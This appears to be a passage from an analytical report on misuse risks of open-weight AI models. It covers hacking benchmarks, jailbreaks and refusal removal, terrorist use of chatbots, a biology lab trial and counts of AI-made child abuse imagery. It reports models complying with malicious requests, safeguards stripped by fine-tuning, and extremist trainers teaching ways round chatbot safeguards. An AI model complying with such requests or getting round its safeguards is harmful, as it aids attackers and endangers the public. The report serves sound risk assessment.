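One of its tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for milestones, from crashing the program to taking it over completely. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

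CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, and overstate what an outsider could get from the closed ones.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 was willing to help with cyberattacks. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model never refused when it worked as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns per task.

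These results are consistent if GLM-5.2's refusal training responds mainly to stated intent, since nothing in the ExploitBench tasks indicates a crime. Removing the refusals may therefore add almost nothing for exploit writing, which agrees with Zabihi and Pelaseyed's finding that refusals rarely held back the original models they tested.

### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading closed models. The table shows Kimi K3's results on the two main tests, along with Mythos Preview's score from CAISI's earlier assessment.

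| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32% | 17 |
| Leading closed US models | 57% (Mythos Preview) | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 scored three points higher here than in CAISI's first test, so small differences in ExploitBench scores mean little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models is larger on the milestones than in the overall scores. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 on average.

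Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. A real company may be harder to break into, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers built in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

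### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards.

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as the leading closed models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that in a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

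Government testers broadly confirmed the improvement. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and placed it about four months behind the best American models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

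Anthropic published the most alarming assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), on September 29. It compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the main results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

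GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed about equally in Anthropic's test, since a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's 12% success rate is consistent with the 54% that Z.ai reported, because Anthropic counted only complete exploits and Z.ai's figure includes partial credit. The two models are also close when partial credit is included, with GLM-5.3 at 54% and Mythos Preview at 57%. But Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Mythos 5 was well ahead by then.

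Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on a popular browser. One researcher had it work for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Anthropic sells competing guarded models, but its capability results are credible because CAISI's ranking and Z.ai's own scores are consistent with them. Anthropic's judgement that the release "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do deserves more caution, because it rests on tests of the model rather than evidence of attackers using it.

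### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

In Anthropic's simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. The 100% rate came from a modified version of the model, and the lower rates came from the weights as Z.ai published them. None of the methods worked against guarded Claude models, partly because outsiders can't edit Claude's weights.

These percentages measure only willingness. The simulation didn't run any code, as Blanco points out, so nobody knows how many of the attacks would have worked. Removing the refusals cost Anthropic at most a few thousand dollars in computing, and criminals don't have to pay that, because several developers published modified versions within days of the release.

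Hardware is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than a home computer has. A criminal without a suitable server has to rent one or use a commercial host, and both leave payment records.

### How far to trust the tests

The security research firm Irregular also tested Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

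Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That lag is twice CAISI's estimate. The lag evidently depends on the test and seems to be longer for attacks with many dependent steps than for single exploits. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern.

Memorized code can also inflate the scores. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source code. It reproduced code from its training data, and this contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone changed, but this helps much less against a real target, where the flaw is usually part of the original. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to.

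Irregular found that closed models relied on memory too, so the problem doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models. But it makes it harder to estimate from any of these scores how likely an attack on a real company is to succeed.

### Attacks outside tests

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting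 critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

Open models and resold access are different problems, because a company can still filter requests from a resold account or close the account. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from each, and the FBI's term "AI-enabled" could cover both. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but agents of all kinds were improving and getting cheaper then, so the timing is only weak evidence that the release caused it.

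The best-documented AI-assisted attacks involve closed models. Anthropic has reported that criminals and spies used Claude, including in what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on closed models, though OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test and no criminal was involved. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But companies monitor closed models much more closely than open ones, which skews the record towards closed models.

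A few cases do involve a named open-weight model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The team linked the malware to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service rather than running it themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut them off. The commands were simple enough for any competent programmer to write, so the model probably added little to what the group could already do.

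Much of the evidence on newer open-weight models consists of forum discussions and experts' comments. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites the security consultant Jason Baker, who said that soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily it could be talked out of its refusals. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access could now build their own tools from the model. But Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real attacks "just aren't that good right now". He thought few criminals yet had the skill to use AI for attacks on a much larger scale, however much they wanted to.

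### Lambert's case that little has changed

On October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. He also argued that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with incidents increasing faster but no sudden jump in risk. He wrote that the prediction of disaster was falsifiable and looked likely to be wrong.

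A wave of disclosures later that month, called "Black October", revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also acknowledged that he isn't a security expert.

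Defenders and researchers find many of the security flaws that are disclosed, and a disclosed flaw isn't itself an attack. Even a working exploit is only part of an attack. In one example from Lambert, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 in a test to build a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get the intended victims to visit the site.

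Lambert's evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because it depends on whether investigators can identify the model. Suppose that criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by early October, and that each had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to it. There would be a 60% chance that nobody had heard of any of them. If each had a 30% chance of being linked, that would drop to about 3%.

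Nobody knows the real rate of attacks, and victims may take weeks to discover a break-in. A month without reports is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, which would have been hard to miss, but it doesn't show whether ordinary crime rose slightly or not at all. To show that the release made little difference, Lambert would need figures on successful attacks over a longer period and an estimate of how often investigators can identify the model involved.

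### Saxe's case for expecting more

The security researcher Joshua Saxe made the opposite argument in June, before GLM-5.3 existed, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that the main thing keeping attackers from using the best models was the record this would leave. A hacker using a guarded service had to keep setting up fake accounts and find ways to get the model's help. Even then, the company's logs could later expose the hacker's methods, goals and targets.

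Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed that deterrent. Someone could run it unobserved on eight high-end Nvidia processors, and it would be trivial to make it agree to every request. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He also thought most cybercrime isn't limited by any one task, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change it a great deal. It could help with breaking in, writing malware, finding unknown flaws and keeping up long conversations with scam victims. He thought attackers would probably have their breakthrough before the end of 2026.

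The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered weakens this argument somewhat, since Anthropic's logs evidently didn't deter those attackers. Renting a server or buying access from a criminal host also creates new risks of exposure. Saxe would need evidence that attackers moved to private models once good ones existed. Seized servers could provide it, as could a growing trade in access to GLM models on criminal forums. He would also need to show that attackers who switched succeeded more often or at lower cost, because a criminal who replaces a stolen Claude account with GLM-5.2 gains privacy but may not harm more victims.

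The NCSC's account partly supports both arguments. Attackers have taken up cheap open models, as Saxe expected, and the number of attacks has risen. But the attacks are familiar, and ordinary precautions would stop most of them. This fits Lambert's idea of an acceleration better than the idea of a new class of weapon. Many organisations don't take those precautions, however, and remain vulnerable. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how large the acceleration will be, and settling it will require better incident data.

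### What defenders gain

GLM-5.3 is best at finding flaws, which is also the skill defenders need most. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. The July break-in at Hugging Face is firmer evidence that such models help defenders, because the company used GLM-5.2 to do urgent defensive work that closed models had refused.

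Defenders can sometimes benefit from AI without open weights. Under Anthropic's restricted release, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before any open-weight model could match it. If an open-weight model catches up with a closed one after four months, defenders with access to the closed model have about four months to find and repair the flaws that the open-weight model could be used to exploit. A shorter lag gives them less time, and the lag doesn't help organisations that can't get access.

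After a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Publishing the patch can help attackers target organisations that haven't installed it yet, because it reveals where the flaw was. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit for one publicly known vulnerability for $20.40. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many newly announced flaws and look for organisations that are slow to update.

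Saxe nevertheless opposes keeping the best closed models from most defenders. He says defenders had been fixing flaws found by these models much faster than attackers exploited new ones, and he would accept some misuse of guarded models in exchange for wider defensive use. A Lawfare commentary likewise calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own systems and private ones.

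Better security would help against all attackers, whatever model they use. But delaying access can still help, since a delay of a few months gave the users of Mythos Preview their head start. Saxe's observation about the speed of repairs also dates from June. By late October, according to Lambert, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the teams who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

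## Evidence on biological and chemical weapons and terrorism

Researchers can run an exploit to check whether it works, but they can't make a biological weapon to test a model's advice, so they study parts of the problem. Some ask models to help with terrorist attacks and grade the answers. Others compare how novices do at harmless laboratory work with and without a model, and others collect cases in which attackers used AI.

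### A benchmark for terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the first results of a benchmark built specifically for terrorist misuse of AI. The London non-profit, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI. Its pilot tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were modified versions that third parties had published.

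The requests came in three versions. One said the user wanted to cause harm, one gave no purpose, and one said the user was a researcher. Each model got a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. A persistent user would probably get more from the models, so Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as minimums.

The organisation ran equivalent web searches to establish what a competent person could find in a similar time, and counted an answer as usable help only if it went further. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses met this standard (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW).

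The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content. A test that looks for stock refusal phrases, like the one Lin and colleagues used on downloaded models, would count many of these mixed answers as refusals. Assuming the outright refusals contained no usable help, about three-quarters of the other responses did.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, knives or acquiring firearms. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, suspects that developers trained their models on the questions they expected people to ask.

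Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave instructions that Tech Against Terrorism considered accurate and practical. But these weapons differ enormously in how hard they are to make, and the instructions Tech Against Terrorism describes were for explosives, so the result doesn't show that nine models could help someone make a biological weapon.

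Models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful purpose, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research. Part of that increase probably comes from removing the harmful purpose rather than from adding the research claim. Real attackers have little reason to declare a harmful purpose, so 42% is probably the better estimate of how often models would help them. Models would also fail to help a genuine researcher more than half the time.

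Campbell and colleagues found the opposite with security work, where claims of authorisation made refusals more likely. Models evidently respond differently to different claims about the user.

Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. The two modified models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Each model gave only about 90 responses, just over one for each combination of subject and stated purpose, so small differences in rank mean little. Still, Falcon3's position suggests that an open-weight model can refuse about as reliably as a closed one if nobody has modified it.

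### What modification changed

The two modified models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to establish a typical rate, but their results fit the larger studies of modified models. The two models also had little effect on the pilot's main finding. Even if everything these two agreed to provide was useful, the other 25 models would still have given usable help about 27% of the time.

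Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models in a second round in the autumn, using hundreds of requests. Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that 60% of the models failed, including every abliterated one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety before modification and about 3 after. This compares two versions of the same model, so it is better evidence of the effect of modification than the pilot's averages.

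The 60% failure rate is harder to interpret. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". A model that gives such an answer to one in 200 requests would have about a 63% chance of failing if it received 200 of them, and it would then be graded the same as a model that answers every request. The failure rate also depends on how many modified models the testers included.

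Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its modified version may be far less able to help with an attack than its willingness to answer suggests. Kitson reports that the modified version gave specific details about carrying out attacks, but those details could be wrong. Its score of 3 reflects how rarely it refuses, so a larger model with the same score could be much more dangerous.

Tech Against Terrorism designed the benchmark, graded the answers and announced the results, and it offers to work with developers on testing before release. An independent repeat would therefore be valuable. Other evidence supports the benchmark's finding that guarded models can give dangerous help. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, obtained viable attack plans in covert tests of common platforms (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Generative AI can plan attacks,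 according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) puts the number of platforms at four.

Hadley thinks comparisons with web search understate the danger. Over a long conversation, a model can also correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or encourage someone who might otherwise have given up. His pilot graded single answers, so it couldn't measure these effects. It also couldn't measure how often a model talks someone out of violence, which a fair estimate of the net effect would have to include.

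### Novices in a laboratory

A good written answer is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do the practical work. Most earlier public studies looked at written plans, and the few that included hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials and equipment to use.

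The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use such models. The models ran without safety classifiers and the tasks were unlikely to prompt refusals, so the AI group had roughly the help that a modified model of the same ability would have given them.

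The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

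The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant. The difference in growing cells was significant only among participants who attended regularly. That comparison is less reliable than the main one because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and the model may have affected who stayed.

Participants with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. They also got further on average in the other tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A model seems to have helped people get started, but few in either group finished.

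### What the null result can rule out

With only four successes against five, the data are statistically compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of the control group's or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a rise from about 19% to 40%. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

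Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that people with access to AI were 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35. Given the control group's 6.6% success rate, the best estimate means about two extra successes per 100 people, and the top of the range means about nine. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

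Two extra successes in 100 attempts would be a modest increase for most crimes, but it is harder to dismiss when one success could kill thousands of people. But completing these tasks falls far short of making a weapon. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, do the work without simplifications and complete the steps in the right order, all in secret, though perhaps with more than eight weeks.

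The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models and newer systems built specifically for biology make fewer of these mistakes. The other obstacle was a lack of manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The lack of skill may remain an obstacle for longer, although models that can give feedback on video of a person working could reduce it too.

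Trained biologists might benefit more or less than novices from the same models. They can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which most of the participants could not do, but they also need less help. Among participants who had models, those who used them more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, so the funding is unlikely to have affected the main result.

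### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are of little use for predicting misuse, since other people can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), appears to be the first study of this kind that a developer published about its own release.

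The researchers took the role of an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero with no apparent loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology and on searching the web, and compared the result with other models.

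The altered model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers decided the altered gpt-oss was below it too.

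OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. On most of the tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest, but the other models had not received the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models, so gpt-oss probably added even less to what was already available than the scores suggest. One objection to the conclusion that it added little is that many small additions can add up to a large one.

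Hong and colleagues' trial provides indirect evidence. Access to o3 and some more capable models did not significantly increase how often participants completed the core tasks. A model that only matched o3 probably wouldn't have helped them much more, even without refusals. But a determined group with a million-dollar budget could also hire trained people, and tests on novices don't cover that case.

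Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has since adopted parts of this approach. It co-wrote a risk framework that recommends such tests, and it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, although the concern Axios describes was hacking rather than biology.

Hadley wants developers to go further by trying to remove the refusals from their own models before release and publishing the results. In the summer of 2026, he knew of no major open-weight release with such a test. OpenAI's study comes close because it reports that the refusals could be trained away, but it was meant to measure the resulting danger rather than how much effort an ordinary person would need to remove them.

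### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In 2026 SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both fields. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

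GLM-5.2 may have some biological safeguards even though it refused none of SaferAI's dual-use tasks. CAISI found that it blocks sensitive biology questions less often than American models do, not that it never blocks them. Dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes, such as developing vaccines, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to many biologists. SaferAI's result is therefore less damning than a zero refusal rate on openly malicious requests would be.

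Henry Papadatos of SaferAI drew a broader conclusion: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." As the earlier formula implies, a slightly weaker model that always complies can help a wrongdoer more than the best model can, if the best model nearly always refuses.

If GLM-5.2 really is only a few months behind models from the spring of 2026, it is probably better at biology than the mid-2025 models in Hong and colleagues' trial. But its test scores don't show whether novices would complete more laboratory work with it. The models in the trial also scored well on written tests, and the people using them still mostly failed.

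### Plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or people behind other mass violence got practical help from AI. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause those deaths, because an attacker may have asked a chatbot for information that was easy to find elsewhere, or for advice that made no difference.

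A separate count by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, excludes propaganda. Its *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the total. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

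The totals don't show how many cases involved permissive tools. Where investigators or researchers have named the tool, it has often been an ordinary chatbot. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026). Islamic State trainers had taught commanders how to get round the safeguards, and both of Boko Haram's factions had set up AI units. ASIS International's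 *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (2026) reports that they used AI to prepare, carry out and review missions.

Even good AI advice did not always work in practice. One faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that the group's use of AI had remained conventional.

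A modified model may add little except privacy for a group that can already get a guarded chatbot to help. Privacy matters more to someone planning an attack alone in a European city, whom a guarded chatbot's provider could notice and report, than to fighters in territory that the police can't reach. Investigators may still find a modified model and saved conversations on a seized computer.

The privacy of permissive tools also makes their use harder to count, so the known cases probably overrepresent guarded services, as they do for cyberattacks. In its October work, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations were using modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is weak evidence that they aren't using them, because much of the use that matters would be invisible.

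Researchers disagree about what terrorists are likely to do next. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and adaptable technology. Hadley accepts most of that reasoning but thinks it is a reason to worry more about modified models. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap and adaptable, and that no provider can watch its user or withdraw access.

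His description fits small models better than large ones. A modified 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop but may give poor advice. A modified GLM-5.3 needs far more memory than a home computer has. A chatbot on a phone is easier to use than either, which may be why Boko Haram's members used chatbots. More attackers could turn to permissive models if the safeguards on guarded services became harder to bypass, or if a permissive host made a large modified model as easy to use as a phone chatbot. The clearest evidence of this change would be cases in which a guarded model refused and the attacker then moved to a permissive one.

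## Evidence on sexual images made without consent and child abuse material

Someone who asks an image model for a fake nude picture of a classmate has almost nothing left to do once the model produces it. The picture can humiliate the classmate as soon as anyone else sees it, and if she is under 18, making it is a crime in the UK even if nobody shares it. By contrast, a novice with good instructions for making a virus still has to do the laboratory work, and a hacker with a working exploit still has to get it to a target.

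The task also takes little ability. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, date the main change to 2021–2022, when open-weight image models let people without technical skills make such pictures. In the earlier formula, (1 − *r*) × *c*, ability (*c*) is already high for still images, so the chance of success depends mostly on how often the model refuses (*r*). An old image model that never refuses is therefore more useful to an offender than the best model if it always refuses.

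The number of available models also matters more here than in hacking. One good hacking model can serve every attacker, so a twentieth adds little risk. But a model adapted to produce images of a particular woman exposes her to abuse even if thousands of models already do this for other people.

### Counts of child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child abuse material and works to get it removed, publishes some of the most detailed counts. Its analysts assess each item under UK law, and the table shows the realistic AI-made material they judged criminal. The 2024 figure for still images is the IWF's two-year total minus the other figures.

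| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the figures |

The IWF publicised its latest figures in late September 2026, and headlines reported that six months had already produced more images than the whole of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the IWF's annual figure, but the increase is close to 40% with either total. However, 2025 was a low year for still images, which had fallen by about a third since 2024. The rate in early 2026 was about 1.8 times the 2024 rate, a large rise but smaller than the comparison with 2025 suggests.

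AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose sharply in 2025, while still images fell. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, analysts noticed that producers seemed to be switching to video as developers released several open-weight video models. A lack of ability had apparently limited offenders' production of videos, but within about a year it no longer did.

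The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them. The 8,029 images and videos from 2025 came from only 491 reports, so a few large collections can change the annual figure considerably. Reports rose by 154% that year, but images and videos rose by only about 14%.

AI-made images were about 1% of the 449,298 child abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The real share could be higher because analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata (information stored with the file) indicates this, so they may count a convincing fake as a photograph. If 1% of the other images were unrecognised fakes, the true number of AI-made images would be nearly double the published one.

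The AI-made material was more severe on average. In 2025, 65% of the AI-made videos fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) interprets this as evidence that offenders are using AI to make more violent material. That is plausible, since a model can depict acts that were never filmed, but part of the difference could come from analysts finding the two kinds of video in different places.

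Most fake images of children probably never reach a hotline. The same report cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within a year. In the UK, under-18s can use the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

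### Whether synthetic images have victims

Offenders make much of the known synthetic material with image models adapted using pictures of real victims, so the argument that a fully synthetic image harms no child fails for that material. The IWF describes a woman in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight. Offenders have trained a model on the old pictures and share it for free, so new images of her can keep appearing. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models, some made to resemble identified victims or child actors.

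The substitution argument is harder to test. In a 2021 survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity, 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought contact. The survey covered abuse material in general and relied on self-reports, so it can't show that viewing caused the contact or that AI images have the same effect. But it doesn't support the idea of a harmless substitute, and the Internet Watch Foundation knows of no evidence for one.

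Synthetic images can harm children who don't appear in them. Police may spend days trying to identify a child who doesn't exist, or mistake a real photograph of a child who needs rescuing for a synthetic one. Defendants can also claim that genuine evidence is fake.

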